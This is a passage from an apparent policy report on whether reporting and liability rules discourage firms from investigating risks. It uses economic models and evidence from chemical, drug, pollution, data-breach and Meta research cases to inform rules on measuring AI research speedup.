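A duty to monitor also makes the firm's threat to monitor believable. Employees often can't tell whether anyone listens to the recordings. If announcing that it will listen is enough to reduce the number of offenders to three, the firm expects to pay 0.6 of a fine if it never listens and 1.5 fines if it does. Employees can work this out, so they may ignore the announcement. A penalty for not monitoring gives the firm a reason to listen.

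### Lower penalties for firms that report themselves

Kaplow and Shavell's *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994) studies how to get offenders to come forward. Suppose the fine for an offence is $1 million and the chance of discovery is 10%, so an offender who keeps quiet pays $100,000 on average. If the government charges slightly less than $100,000 to anyone who confesses, offenders confess. Breaking the law still costs them almost as much, so it remains almost as unattractive. The government saves the cost of investigating those who confessed, and offenders who dislike risk prefer a certain payment to a small chance of a huge one.

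An offender in this model reports if the reduced fine is below the full fine multiplied by the chance of discovery. The model has no separate condition for auditing because offenders already know what they have done. *Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000) studies firms that have to investigate before they know whether they have committed a violation.

### When a firm has to look in order to know

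Pollution rules can be so technical that a company doesn't know whether its factory complies. Pfaff and Sanchirico describe how the Coors Brewing Company, during a costly review of its Colorado brewery, discovered that spilled beer was producing illegal ethanol emissions. Coors disclosed this, and the state sought more than $1 million in fines for a violation it would never have found by itself.

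A small example illustrates their model, with amounts in thousands of dollars. A plant is causing harm of 100, but its managers don't know how. The cause is equally likely to be a valve, which costs 20 to replace, or a furnace, which costs 150. An audit would identify the cause. Replacing a faulty valve would save society 80, but replacing a faulty furnace would cost more than the harm, so it is better to leave it. The audit is therefore worth 40 to society on average, before its cost.

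The audit also leaves a paper trail, which raises the chance that the regulator discovers the harm from 25% to 50%. The regulator sets the fine at 200, so a plant that has audited faces an expected fine of 100, equal to the harm, and makes the right decision about repairs. A plant that hasn't audited faces an expected fine of only 50. If it audits, it spends 20 on a valve half the time and expects to pay 100 for a bad furnace the other half, an average of 60. Since 60 is more than 50, the managers would turn down the audit even if it were free.

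The audit is worth less to the plant than to society in both cases. If the furnace is to blame, the audit only doubles the plant's expected fine. If the valve is to blame, replacing it prevents harm of 100 but saves the plant only the 50 it would have expected to pay in fines without the audit. The plant would pay nothing for the audit unless the fine exceeded 340. At 400, it would pay up to 15, but if the furnace were to blame, it would then spend 150 on a new one to prevent harm of 100.

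Pfaff and Sanchirico would fine firms more if they haven't investigated. If the fine is 200 for a plant that has audited and 400 for one that hasn't, ignorance costs the plant 100 and an audit lowers that to 60, so the plant will pay up to 40 for the audit, which is also what the audit is worth to society. The regulator seldom knows who has audited, so Pfaff and Sanchirico suggest three other ways to set the fine. The regulator can charge less if it found the violation through the kind of documents that audits produce. It can charge less to firms that report themselves, such as 100 for a plant that reports and 400 for one that the regulator catches. Or it can add a penalty for any harm that the firm would have repaired had it known, such as by charging 600 for a bad valve and 200 for a bad furnace.

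The discount for reporting works here only because the full fine has also risen. Suppose the regulator kept the full fine at 200 and charged 99 to plants that report. A plant that had audited and found a bad furnace would report it, since keeping quiet would cost 100 on average. But no plant would audit, because ignorance would still cost only 50. So a discount big enough to make firms report violations they know about may still be too small to make them audit. Pfaff and Sanchirico also warn that firms might confess to minor violations to distract the regulator from serious ones.

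The state could also promise not to use firms' own findings against them. Arlen and Kraakman doubt that a firm would believe this promise, because the authorities would have to ignore what they knew and prove the offence with other evidence. Many American states have nevertheless protected environmental audits in some form. Guerrero and Innes found that limited protections tended to reduce pollution, while broad immunity increased it.

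### What the firm knew, what it should have known, and what it caused

Some laws punish a firm only for harm it knew about and did not repair. A negligence rule punishes harm that a careful firm would have found and repaired. Strict liability makes the firm liable for the harm whatever it knew. The table applies these standards to the plant, with a fine of 200 unless stated otherwise. Costs after an audit exclude the auditor's fee.

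| The plant pays for | Expected cost without an audit | Expected cost after an audit | Most it would pay for an audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm it knew about and didn't repair | 0 | 60 | Nothing |
| Harm it should have found and repaired | 25 | 10 | 15 |
| Any harm, whatever it knew | 50 | 60 | Nothing |
| Any harm, with a fine of 400 if it didn't audit | 100 | 60 | 40 |

The knowledge standard, which penalizes a firm only for harm it knew about, rewards ignorance most, because a plant that never looks owes nothing. Ordinary criminal rules on pollution tend to work this way. Pfaff and Sanchirico contrast them with their own penalty for harm the firm would have repaired had it known, which punishes the firm for not knowing.

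Under the negligence rule, a plant is liable for a bad valve even if it didn't know about it. An audit can't hurt a plant with a bad furnace, because no careful firm would have replaced the furnace. The plant therefore has some reason to audit, but it values the audit at 15 rather than 40 because the regulator would probably never have discovered the valve.

Strict liability ignores what the plant knew, so it rewards ignorance in the table only because the audit raises the chance that the regulator discovers the harm. If the regulator always discovered the harm, it could set the fine at 100. The plant would then pay 100 without an audit and 60 with one, so it would value the audit at exactly 40. As Pfaff and Sanchirico note, Shavell had found in a 1992 model that strict liability works well when investigating doesn't affect detection. Whether strict liability discourages a firm from investigating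 therefore depends on whether investigating makes detection more likely.

The doctrine of wilful blindness doesn't necessarily lead firms to investigate. If a court treated a plant that had deliberately avoided an audit as if it had known about the harm, the plant's expected cost without an audit would rise from 0 to 50, as under strict liability, but it still wouldn't audit. It is also hard to decide what a company, as opposed to a person, knew. According to the law article *Corporate liability standards*, it is undesirable in most cases for courts to inquire into a corporation's state of mind at all.

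### Speedup is not an offence

Research speedup differs from fraud and pollution because a high figure usually isn't a violation, though it may trigger duties. When a securities firm records calls, some brokers stop committing fraud, but measuring a developer's research doesn't slow it down. In Arlen and Kraakman's example, this would mean that all five employees went on as before and monitoring raised expected fines from one to two and a half. Managers also have some interest in stopping fraud, whereas they want faster research. Measuring speedup therefore lacks the deterrent effect that can make monitoring worthwhile for a firm under strict liability. The remaining reason to measure is the figure's value to the business.

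A law could require safeguards above a speedup of 2x. A developer that ran at 3x without them would be violating the law, and could comply by adding the safeguards or slowing down. Pfaff and Sanchirico's model fits this case quite well, with measuring the speedup as the audit and adding the safeguards as the repair.

A regulator is probably less likely to discover an unmeasured speedup than pollution. An inspector can test a river without the factory's help, but an outsider can hardly estimate speedup without a developer's internal data. Suppose the regulator had only a 5% chance of discovering the violation if the developer hadn't measured, instead of 25%. Under strict liability with a fine of 200, the expected fine for a developer that hadn't measured would then be 10 instead of 50. To raise the expected fine to 100, the regulator would have to set the fine for that developer at 2,000 instead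 of 400. A regulator that could demand code records and training logs, and had staff able to interpret them, would be more likely to discover the violation and could set a smaller fine.

California's duty to summarise "any assessment" works like a knowledge standard, since a company with no assessment has nothing to summarise. In the plant example, this kind of standard rewards ignorance most. However, the plant avoided an expected cost of 60 by not looking, and a developer avoids much less, because a high speedup figure leads at most to a summary sent to a state office. The reward for not measuring would grow if legislators kept the wording and required costly safeguards when the figure was high.

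Strict liability carries over better if it applies to the harm that fast research causes rather than to the speedup itself. A disaster would be visible even if the developer had measured nothing, so ignorance wouldn't help the developer escape liability. Polinsky and Shavell's finding that disclosure rules make no difference under strict liability is consistent with this. Under a negligence rule, a recorded speedup of 3x could help victims argue that the developer should have been more careful, which would give the developer a reason not to record it.

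Strict liability would still give an AI developer only a weak incentive to measure how much AI speeds up its research, because the developer might be unable to pay for a disaster. A court might also be unable to establish that the speed of the research, and not some other mistake, caused the disaster. Any payment would come after the disaster, whereas regulators want the figure to prevent one.

Kaplow and Shavell's discount is harder to apply to AI developers. A fine moves money from the offender to the state, so the state loses little by reducing it for those who confess, as long as breaking the law remains unattractive. But safeguards protect people, so if a regulator rewarded a developer for reporting a 3x speedup by weakening its security requirements, the public would lose protection where the risk was highest. A discount could still sensibly apply to penalties for past violations, such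 as a fine for having spent four months above the threshold without safeguards.

Arlen and Kraakman's argument for penalising firms that fail to monitor carries over best to AI developers. A court can establish whether a developer ran a study, but it can't easily establish whether the true speedup was 1.8x or 2.4x. However, the argument requires courts to recognise proper monitoring, which is a serious obstacle because there is no agreed method for measuring speedup. If the duty to monitor is vague, a developer might run only a rough staff survey.

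Their point about believable threats also applies to a developer that publicly promises to measure its speedup. The developer gains approval when it makes the promise, and can later save money and avoid an awkward result by skipping the measurement. California's fine for breaking a published safety framework gives the developer a reason to keep the promises in its framework, but also a reason to make few of them.

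## Did chemical, drug and pollution rules discourage testing?

The models predict that a firm will look less hard for bad news if it has to report what it finds. Chemical makers, drug companies and factory owners have had reporting duties for decades, so their record is a test of that prediction. Researchers have found many untested products, but they have had much more trouble showing that reporting duties are the cause, because firms also have other reasons not to test.

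### Chemicals: a duty to report and no duty to test

Section 8(e) of the US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 requires a company that makes, imports, processes or distributes a chemical to tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) immediately if it obtains information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that the chemical poses a substantial risk to health or the environment. The section does not require the company to test the chemical.

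EPA interprets the duty broadly. According to its *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program* (1991), preliminary results count, and a company that sees a significant increase in tumours in an animal study should report it even if the company thinks other evidence outweighs it. Companies should also report serious effects of a chemical still in development, even if they believe nobody has been exposed to it. A company that gets an unwelcome result in a small pilot study may therefore have to report it, even if it stops testing there.

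EPA's power to order tests under section 4 was much weaker. The agency had to show that existing data were insufficient, and either that the chemical might present an unreasonable risk or that large quantities were reaching people or the environment. For an untested chemical with modest exposure, EPA therefore needed some evidence of risk before it could order tests. *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (Wagner 1997) cites a government audit which found that by 1989 EPA had received complete test data for only six chemicals.

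Companies also had to notify EPA before making a new chemical and hand over any safety tests they had, but they didn't have to run any. Wagner cites a 1983 study by a research office of Congress in which only about 17% of these notices contained any information on long-term effects.

### The argument that the Act rewarded ignorance

Lyndon (1989), in *Information Economics and Chemical Toxicity*, argued that the law could produce more and better data if lawmakers gave more attention to the economics of research. Toxicity data can put customers off a product, so a manufacturer has little commercial reason to pay for them. Wagner, who builds on Lyndon's work, added that regulation could discourage testing further. A company that reports a bad result can expect EPA to demand more tests or begin lengthy proceedings about restricting the chemical, both of which it could probably have escaped by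 not testing.

Most of Wagner's article is about lawsuits. Someone who develops cancer decades after working with a chemical must produce scientific research showing that the chemical can cause that kind of illness. If nobody has done the research, the plaintiff usually loses. Testing one chemical for cancer and birth defects cost between $300,000 and $700,000 in 1982, and by 1996 the cancer tests alone cost $2 million to $4 million. A manufacturer that paid for these tests might produce evidence that plaintiffs could use against it.

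Wagner separates questions that science can't yet answer, for instance because it would be unethical to feed suspected poisons to people, from questions that remain open only because nobody has paid for the study. She objects only to the second kind of ignorance. An AI company with no speedup figure could likewise say that no method exists for measuring it, and a regulator would have to judge how much of that ignorance the company could have prevented.

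Her main evidence about testing comes from a 1984 survey by the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science. The council estimated how much anyone knew about the toxicity of several groups of substances.

| Group | Number of substances | Enough data for at least a partial health assessment | No toxicity data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs and their inactive ingredients | 1,815 | 36% | 25% |
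| Pesticides and their inactive ingredients | 3,350 | 34% | 38% |
| Food additives | 8,627 | 19% | 46% |
| Cosmetic ingredients | 3,410 | 16% | 56% |
| Industrial chemicals, at least 1 million pounds a year | 12,860 | 11% | 78% |
| Industrial chemicals, under 1 million pounds a year | 13,911 | 12% | 76% |
| Industrial chemicals, output unknown | 21,752 | 10% | 82% |

Regulators generally required tests before a company could sell a new drug or pesticide, and researchers knew the most about those two groups. They knew the least about industrial chemicals, which companies could sell without testing. Companies had tested the chemicals they made in large quantities no more often than those they made in smaller quantities, and the council found that the amount of testing was unrelated to how worrying a chemical's physical and chemical properties looked.

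These figures are good evidence that firms test more when the law requires it, but weak evidence that section 8(e) made them test less. The survey covers only one point in time, so it can't show whether testing fell after the duty took effect in 1977. The Act doesn't cover cosmetic ingredients, and most needed no approval before sale, yet a smaller share of them than of industrial chemicals had no data. This comparison is rough, because people put cosmetics on their skin, which gives sellers a reason to test that the maker of an industrial solvent may not have.

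Wagner also looked at 43 little-studied chemicals. Each typically appeared in ten to a thousand times as many patents as toxicity studies, and the number of patents was almost unrelated to the number of long-term animal studies (a correlation of 0.09). Firms were spending money on new uses of these chemicals but little on their safety, though we can't tell why from these figures.

Wagner's article also gives other reasons why companies don't test their chemicals. Competitors who sell the same chemical benefit from a safety study without paying for it. Customers assume that products are safe, and can't link an illness to something they touched twenty years ago. Managers change jobs long before the harm appears. Most chemicals would have gone untested for these reasons even without section 8(e), and the threat of lawsuits would have discouraged testing too. The reporting duty probably discouraged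 it further, but nobody has measured how much.

### An amnesty for old studies

Around 1990, some chemical companies complained that EPA's fines for late reports were so high that they deterred companies from checking their old studies and reporting them. EPA denied having changed the rules, but in February 1991 it offered a one-time amnesty, and its notice set out the terms in advance.

A company that joined the amnesty had to search its files and hand over every study it should have reported. It paid $15,000 for each study of effects in humans and $6,000 for each other study, up to a total of $1 million. A company with only animal studies would reach the limit at its 167th study and pay nothing for any more. Outside the amnesty, the maximum fine was at least $25,000 a day for each violation, so withholding a single study for a year could in theory cost a company about $9 million.

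Companies that took part still had to accept that each study they submitted was a violation, give up their right to a hearing, and let EPA count these violations against them if they broke section 8(e) again. EPA said it intended to pursue companies that stayed out. It later gave more time to companies with many records to review, but EPA (1991) warned that it would look unfavourably on requests for extensions from companies that had not yet submitted anything.

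Companies handed over thousands of studies. This is closer to evidence against strategic ignorance than for it, because the companies, or somebody they had paid, had done the research despite the duty to report. A company that knew a study was reportable and kept it back was concealing it, which is different from choosing not to do the research.

Some of the companies may have made honest mistakes. According to EPA's notice, some had misread the law and wrongly dismissed serious findings after weighing them against other evidence. At other companies, a study may have sat in an archive without anyone checking whether the law covered it. If managers avoided checking because they feared the fines, that was strategic ignorance about their own files, though not about the chemicals. This matches the companies' complaint, but companies that wanted lower fines had an obvious reason to complain. A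 company that had knowingly hidden studies would also have been glad to report them for $6,000 each, so the amnesty's success doesn't show which explanation was more common.

The amnesty casts some doubt on Wagner's argument, because companies had evidently done a fair amount of unpublished research. Wagner thought it unlikely that manufacturers did plenty of testing and kept the results private, because firms caught with damaging research had paid so heavily in court. Still, a few thousand studies spread over nearly 50,000 industrial chemicals could leave most of them untested. Wagner also noted that some firms taught their staff which documents never to create, and an amnesty could not recover those.

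In a later case, the studies clearly existed. In 2004, EPA accused DuPont of failing to report information about PFOA, a chemical used to make Teflon. During the settlement negotiations, DuPont sent the agency 41 boxes of documents without conceding that it had to report any of them. EPA wrote in its settlement memorandum that the boxes contained three more studies it should have received. Two were toxicity studies from 1997, several years after the amnesty, and in one of them rats inhaled a related chemical.

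DuPont settled in 2005 for $16.5 million. The Los Angeles Times' *DuPont Settles Charges That It Hid Toxic Risk Data* reported that $6.25 million of this was for environmental projects, leaving a fine of $10.25 million. Seven of the eight counts were for breaches of section 8(e), according to WaterWorld's *DuPont to pay $16.5 million to settle EPA case over Teflon chemical*, and an EPA official called the fine the largest civil administrative penalty the agency had ever obtained.

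The amnesty and the DuPont case both resemble the earlier example of a developer that measures a high figure and hides it because it is unlikely to be caught. They show that when enforcement of a reporting duty is uncertain, companies can do a good deal of research without reporting it. There is little evidence on whether heavier enforcement would have stopped the research.

### Publicity and the 2016 reform

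*Toxic Ignorance*, a 1997 study by the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), a campaign group, found that more than two thirds of the chemicals made in the largest volumes in the United States had no public results from even basic health tests. EPA checked the following year and found that 43% of these chemicals had no toxicity information and only 7% had a full set of basic data, according to a summary by the Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group.

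EDF had written to the heads of the 100 largest chemical manufacturers, asking them to test their high-volume chemicals by 2000. EDF's *Eleven Major Chemical Makers Agree to Health Tests; Some Refuse* (1997) reported the replies and named companies that had expressly declined. The industry then agreed to a much larger programme. EDF's *Industry to Test 2,800 Major Chemicals for Health, Environmental Effects* estimated its cost at $500 million to $700 million, or roughly $180,000 to $250,000 per chemical. Karen Florini, an EDF lawyer, said the programme would end the "ignorance-is-bliss era in chemical regulation".

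Section 8(e) was still in force when the companies agreed to test, so they would still have had to report any alarming result to EPA. That duty therefore can't have been an overwhelming reason not to test. By then, having no data had become embarrassing, and Vice President Gore was pressing the industry to act. The companies may have agreed to the tests they feared least, since basic screening tests are less likely than long-term cancer studies to produce evidence that is useful in court.

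Since Congress rewrote the Act in 2016, EPA has been able to order a company to test a chemical when the agency needs the information to evaluate it, without first finding that the chemical may be dangerous. EPA must also systematically review existing chemicals to decide which may need regulation, according to a summary by the compliance publisher J. J. Keller. If EPA lacks the information to judge a new chemical that a company wants to sell, it must restrict the chemical until it knows more, so missing information now puts the maker at a disadvantage that it didn't before.

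For chemicals already on sale, the reform helps only once EPA gets to them. Congress did not require a minimum set of tests for every chemical, so until then a company can still sell an old, unstudied one. Section 8(e) also remains in force. Wagner's *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (2022) still called for liability rules requiring companies to investigate the widespread harms they may be causing, as well as disclose what they already know.

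### Drugs before approval

Denison, in an article proposing reforms to chemical law, writes that industrial chemicals enjoy a "presumption of innocence", whereas drugs and pesticides are guilty until proven innocent. A company can't sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) agrees that trials have shown it to be safe and effective. The company has to report serious and unexpected side effects during those trials, as well as any animal test that suggests a significant risk to people. Companies run the trials despite these reporting rules because they can't sell the drug otherwise.

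Once a drug is on the market, the company again has a reason to avoid bad news. It already has its approval, and another large safety trial could drive away customers, lead to a warning on the label or give evidence to people who are suing. Polinsky and Shavell cite estimates that drug and biotechnology companies spent $51.3 billion on research and development in 2005, mostly on testing products, and that the twenty largest drug makers spent about $800 million on monitoring the safety of approved drugs in 2003. The two figures cover different years and different sets of companies, and trials for approval would be expensive anyway. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that companies spend far less on studying a drug's safety once sales no longer depend on it.

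Merck's painkiller Vioxx shows how this can happen inside a company. In November 2004, the *New York Times* reported that Merck's executives had met in May 2000 to consider a trial that would directly test whether Vioxx harmed the heart. According to a slide prepared for the meeting, there was no compelling marketing need for the trial, the data would arrive too late, and "the implied message is not favorable". Merck did not run the trial. It withdrew the drug in September 2004, after a trial of whether Vioxx prevented colon growths showed a higher risk of heart attacks and strokes. Merck maintained that it had acted responsibly.

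This is unusually good evidence of motive because it comes from an internal document written at the time, but the slide doesn't mention any duty to report. The worry was that doctors would see the trial itself as a sign that Merck doubted its drug. A company considering a speedup study could have the same worry about investors or regulators, and repealing a reporting law would not remove it.

### Trial registers and promised studies

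If companies publish only the trials with good results, one remedy is to make them register every trial at the start. The US government opened a public register, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000. Leading medical journals began refusing to publish unregistered trials in 2005, and a 2007 law required companies to post results for many trials within a year of finishing them.

Registration seems to have changed what researchers report. Kaplan and Irvin compared large trials of treatments for heart disease that a US government institute had funded. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit, compared with 2 of the 25 published later. One likely reason is that researchers who register their main outcome in advance can't later replace it with a more flattering one. Other things changed over the same period, including the quality of the ordinary care that new treatments were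 compared with.

The duty to post results worked less well. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) checked 4,209 trials whose results were due under the 2007 law. Only 41% had posted them on time, and 64% had posted them at all. The FDA could fine sponsors more than $10,000 a day for late results but had not yet fined anyone.

None of this shows whether registration made companies run fewer trials, as the model by Dahm and colleagues predicts. A register lists the trials that companies began, and nobody can count the ones they decided against. Companies seeking approval also had to run trials whatever the rules on publishing them, so any deterrent effect would fall mainly on optional studies of drugs already on sale. A sceptic could fairly conclude that disclosure rules in medicine worked without reducing testing much, but only because another rule required most of the testing.

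The FDA also asks companies for particular studies of drugs after approval. Before 2007 it often had to rely on companies' promises, and in 2006 it reported that companies had not started 797 of 1,231 outstanding studies, or 65%. The 2007 law gave the FDA the power to require safety studies of approved drugs and to fine companies that didn't do them. Woloshin and colleagues (2017) followed 614 studies that the FDA had required, or companies had promised, in 2009 and 2010. After five to six years, companies had finished 54% of them and had not started 20%, while the rest were still running or late.

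The two figures don't show how much the new powers helped, because the 65% leaves out every study that companies had already completed. The later figure shows that nearly half the required work can remain unfinished after five years. Some delays have innocent causes, such as patients' reluctance to join a trial and risk getting a placebo when their doctor can prescribe the drug. If companies delayed most on the drugs that worried them most, that would be stronger evidence of strategic ignorance, but these figures don't show whether they did.

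### Pollution audits

In 1995, EPA adopted an audit policy meant to make companies less afraid of the evidence that audits create. If a company finds a violation through systematic self-checking, reports it promptly, repairs it and meets several other conditions, EPA drops the punitive part of the fine. If the company meets every condition except systematic checking, EPA cuts that part by 75%. EPA can still recover any money the company saved by breaking the rules. The policy doesn't cover violations found through monitoring that the law already requires.

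EPA's *Audit Policy Update* (1996) counted 53 companies that had disclosed violations under the policy or its interim version. EPA had settled with 13 of them, waiving penalties for 12 and greatly reducing them for the other. One company had unsafely stored 65 large electrical capacitors containing over 195 pounds of PCBs, a group of toxic industrial chemicals. EPA waived its $15,000 fine.

From 1993, roughly half the states went further. Some passed privilege laws, which stop the state from using a company's audit report as evidence. Some gave companies immunity from penalties for violations they found and reported themselves, and many did both. EPA objected to these laws because they could shield serious offenders and keep information from the public.

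Unlike chemical law, these policies vary between places and between firms, so researchers can compare their effects. If fear of punishment keeps firms from looking, firms that get more protection should look more. Short and Toffel (2008) studied reporting under EPA's audit policy and found that facilities were more likely to report violations if regulators had recently inspected them or taken other enforcement action against them, and also if they had immunity for what they reported.

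The immunity result is what the theory predicts, but Short and Toffel observed reports rather than audits. As with the chemical amnesty, immunity may have led companies to search for more violations, or only to report those they already knew about. The enforcement result suggests that the threat of an inspection encouraged companies to report violations, which counts against the simple view that tougher regulators make companies avoid looking for them.

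In a separate 2004 study, Pfaff and Sanchirico compared the violations that companies reported under the policy with those that EPA found by its usual methods. The self-reported violations were mostly minor and were more likely to involve missing paperwork than actual pollution. Companies may have avoided looking for serious problems, or found them and repaired them quietly. Paperwork violations may also just be the most common kind and the easiest to find.

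Audits can be observed more directly in Michigan, because a company there must notify the state before an audit if it wants immunity for what it finds. Evans, Liu and Stafford (2011) used these notices to study which manufacturing plants audited themselves and how well the plants later complied with hazardous-waste rules. Plants with poor compliance records were less likely to audit, and auditing had no significant effect on long-run compliance.

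The first result resembles the prediction that those who expect the worst news look least, even though Michigan's law was meant to make it safe to look. But a badly run plant may break the rules and skip audits without anyone having weighed the risk. The second result makes the audits seem less valuable than regulators had hoped. More encouragingly, Toffel and Short (2011) found that facilities which reported violations and committed to policing themselves went on to comply better and pollute less, although these firms had volunteered and may have been improving anyway. The difference Guerrero and Innes found between limited protection and broad immunity suggests that a promise not to punish can also make firms careless.

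Of the three precedents, pollution offers the best evidence that firms respond to what happens to the information they find, though it doesn't show how many audits the fear of fines prevented. When EPA announced its policy in 1995, it cited a Price Waterhouse survey in which more than 90% of the companies that audited themselves said one reason was to find and correct violations before government inspectors found them. The chance of being caught was therefore a reason for these companies to look for problems, though companies that didn't audit might have answered differently.

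## Did data-breach, online-safety and algorithm-audit rules discourage investigation?

The evidence in the chemical and drug cases came mostly from laboratory studies and trials that a company had to commission. Evidence about research speedup would come from a developer's own logs and staff. Companies use the same sources when they investigate a hack, study their users or check their hiring software. In all three settings, some firms appear to have limited what they found out or wrote down, though they seem to have feared lawsuits and bad publicity more than any duty to report.

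### Data breaches

When hackers steal customers' data, American state laws generally require the company to tell the people affected, but they don't require it to say much about how the breach happened. The company usually hires specialists to find that out. Their report may show that the company had ignored a known weakness. Customers who sue can demand relevant documents before the trial, and that finding would help their case.

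Two legal protections limit what plaintiffs can get. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications made for legal advice, including those with experts the lawyer relies on. Work-product immunity covers material that lawyers and their experts prepare for an expected lawsuit. Companies therefore often have an outside law firm hire and direct the investigators.

This failed to protect Capital One, a bank that lost the personal data of 100 million customers in 2019. The bank and its lawyers jointly hired the security firm Mandiant, which wrote a report on how the bank's defences had failed and what it should do next. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank to give the report to the customers who were suing, because the bank hadn't shown that the report would have been different if it hadn't expected a lawsuit.

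Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023), in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, studied how lawyers manage these investigations through 69 interviews of 30 to 60 minutes each, conducted from 2020 to 2022. The interviewees were 28 lawyers, 20 investigators, 16 people from the insurance industry and 5 others, according to a companion paper, *Lessons Lost* by Woods, Böhme and colleagues (2023). They came from about 70% of the law firms and 65% of the investigation firms that worked with more than two cyber insurers.

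All 23 lawyers who discussed written reports said they didn't always encourage investigators to produce one, and about half normally told them not to. One lawyer estimated that three quarters of his cases had reports before the Capital One ruling, and a quarter or fewer did afterwards. An investigator said lawyers asked for a formal report in under 5% of cases, because "we would have to document all the screw ups".

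Several lawyers said they were least likely to want a written report if the company's security had been very poor or a lawsuit was likely, and more willing to have one if the hackers had got past good defences. The written reports therefore make companies look better than they were, much as completed speedup studies would if developers dropped those whose pilots looked bad.

Lawyers also shaped the reports that investigators did write. A former investigator recalled spending two or three days arguing with lawyers who didn't want him to write that a particular server was vulnerable. Many lawyers kept recommendations out of the reports. One explained that if investigators recommended fixing nine weaknesses, the client fixed three, and hackers later exploited one of the other six, the recommendations would become evidence against the client.

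Only some of this is strategic ignorance. A company usually knows a good deal about a breach, because it has to learn how the hackers got in so that it can get them out. Telling the company the findings aloud resembles the earlier example of a speedup study that nobody writes down. But investigators said they were wary of suggesting tests that the lawyers hadn't asked for, so some information is never gathered. A company can also lose what it learned when staff leave. Investigators added that IT managers find it harder to get money for better security if they can't show their bosses a written recommendation.

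The lawyers were cautious partly because early theories about a breach are often wrong. In one case, a chief executive blamed the IT director's computer until time stamps showed that the attack had started before anyone compromised that computer. Some investigators also exaggerate weaknesses to sell more services, and many lawyers thought spoken advice was good enough.

The best argument for confidentiality is that people describe a system's faults more frankly if nobody can use the description against them. Schwarcz and colleagues largely accept this. They propose a new privilege that would cover everything a company produces while responding to a breach, even if the company shared the material with insurers and regulators. In return, companies would have to disclose specified evidence about the attack, so that plaintiffs and regulators could still hold them responsible for poor security.

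They wouldn't extend this privilege to the security tests that companies run before any breach. Courts rarely protect those tests, yet most interviewees thought companies gained enough from finding weaknesses to run them anyway. Lawyers sometimes toned down the results, and one who received a terrible assessment had the testers leave it as a draft. This is evidence against a strong version of strategic ignorance, because companies kept looking for weaknesses even though plaintiffs could obtain the findings, as long as the findings were useful to the companies.

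Schwarcz and colleagues didn't interview companies' in-house lawyers, and they acknowledge that interviews can't establish how common a practice is or what causes it. Woods told The Stack, a technology news site, that the extreme approach is much less common in Britain, where lawsuits over breaches matter less. This rough comparison fits the idea that lawsuits are to blame. But few American breaches lead to lawsuits, and Schwarcz and colleagues suspect that some law firms stress confidentiality partly because it keeps them in charge of the response. If so, some investigations suffer because of the lawyers' own interests.

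Breaches of payment card data are handled differently. The card industry's rules require a certified investigator to examine the breach and share the findings with the industry's standards body. After a large breach in 2013, the retailer Target accepted that plaintiffs could obtain this investigation's findings, and it ran a separate investigation for its lawyers. A company can't avoid producing a record in these cases, because the industry requires the investigation and decides who is qualified to do it.

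### Meta's research on young users

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former employee of Facebook (now Meta), leaked thousands of internal documents, including research the company had commissioned on how Instagram affected teenage girls' feelings about their bodies. A company in that position could do less research, guard it more closely, or continue as before and accept the risk.

Two former researchers told a Senate subcommittee in September 2025 that Meta had suppressed research into harm on its virtual reality headsets. In *Statement of Cayce Savage* (2025), Savage wrote that she had led research on young people's safety in virtual reality and that Meta was uninterested in listening to its users. Jason Sattizahn accused Meta of burying evidence of users' bad experiences, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta ‘Consistently’ Ignores Child Safety, Whistleblowers Testify* (2025).

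Sattizahn's most specific claim concerned an interview in Germany, in which a teenage boy described strangers making sexual advances to children through the headsets. PBS's *Meta whistleblowers testify on child safety research before Senate Judiciary Committee* reports his claim that a supervisor ordered the recording deleted. If the supervisor did so to hide the boy's account, this was concealment rather than strategic ignorance, because Meta's staff had already heard it.

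Other claims come closer to strategic ignorance. The day before the hearing, the *Washington Post* reported on the researchers' documents. It wrote that after the 2021 leak, Meta's lawyers began to screen and sometimes veto research on young users. It also reported that, because of regulatory concerns, lawyers had advised staff not to collect data showing that children were using the headsets.

American children's privacy law helps explain that advice. A service aimed at the general public needs a parent's consent to collect personal data from a child under 13 only if it actually knows that the user is that young. A study that identified such users could therefore create legal duties that Meta wouldn't otherwise have had. The same knowledge standard applied in the pollution example, where a plant that never checked for pollution had no duty under the rule.

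A Meta spokesman said the claims made at the hearing were nonsense and rested on selectively leaked documents. He said Meta had never had a blanket ban on research with young people, and that since the start of 2022 it had approved nearly 180 studies related to its virtual reality division on issues including youth safety and well-being. Meta said of the German interview that privacy rules require companies to delete information about children under 13 if they collected it without a parent's verified consent.

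Both sides could be partly right. Meta could have approved 180 studies while its lawyers turned down the ones most likely to embarrass it, and the total doesn't show how many proposals they rejected or changed. A lawyer who tells researchers not to gather data on young children may be protecting the children's privacy, the company, or both. Shortly after the hearing, a group of senators asked Meta for its internal research and its procedures for reviewing research proposals, according to *Blackburn Leads Bipartisan Colleagues in Demanding Answers from Meta* (2025), a statement from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office. A list of proposals from before and after the leak, with the reasons for each rejection, would be much better evidence than either side's examples.

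A court filing by school districts suing Meta and other social media companies, reported by Reuters in November 2025, alleged that Meta dropped a research project in 2020 after finding that people who stopped using Facebook for a week felt less depressed, anxious and lonely. Meta said it stopped because the study's method was flawed. If the allegation is correct, this resembles the earlier example of a company that cancels a speedup trial after an alarming first result. But Meta ended the project before Haugen's leak, so the leak can't explain that decision, and the study wasn't specifically about young users.

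In October 2025 a judge in Washington, DC, found that Meta's lawyers had advised researchers to block or limit findings about harm to teenagers to reduce the company's liability. She ruled that attorney-client privilege didn't protect the messages. Meta called the exchanges routine legal advice and said nobody had deleted any findings. The judge was deciding which documents the city could use in its lawsuit, not whether Meta had broken the law. Still, her ruling supports the claim that lawyers influenced what researchers recorded more strongly than the witnesses' testimony does.

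Neither the ruling nor the testimony establishes that Meta did less research overall because of the leak. A reporting law was not the main pressure, since no American law required Meta to publish these studies. If its lawyers did narrow the research, they were worried about leaks, lawsuits and the privacy rules. An AI developer could have the same worries about a speedup study whether or not any law required it to report the result.

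### Hiring software in New York

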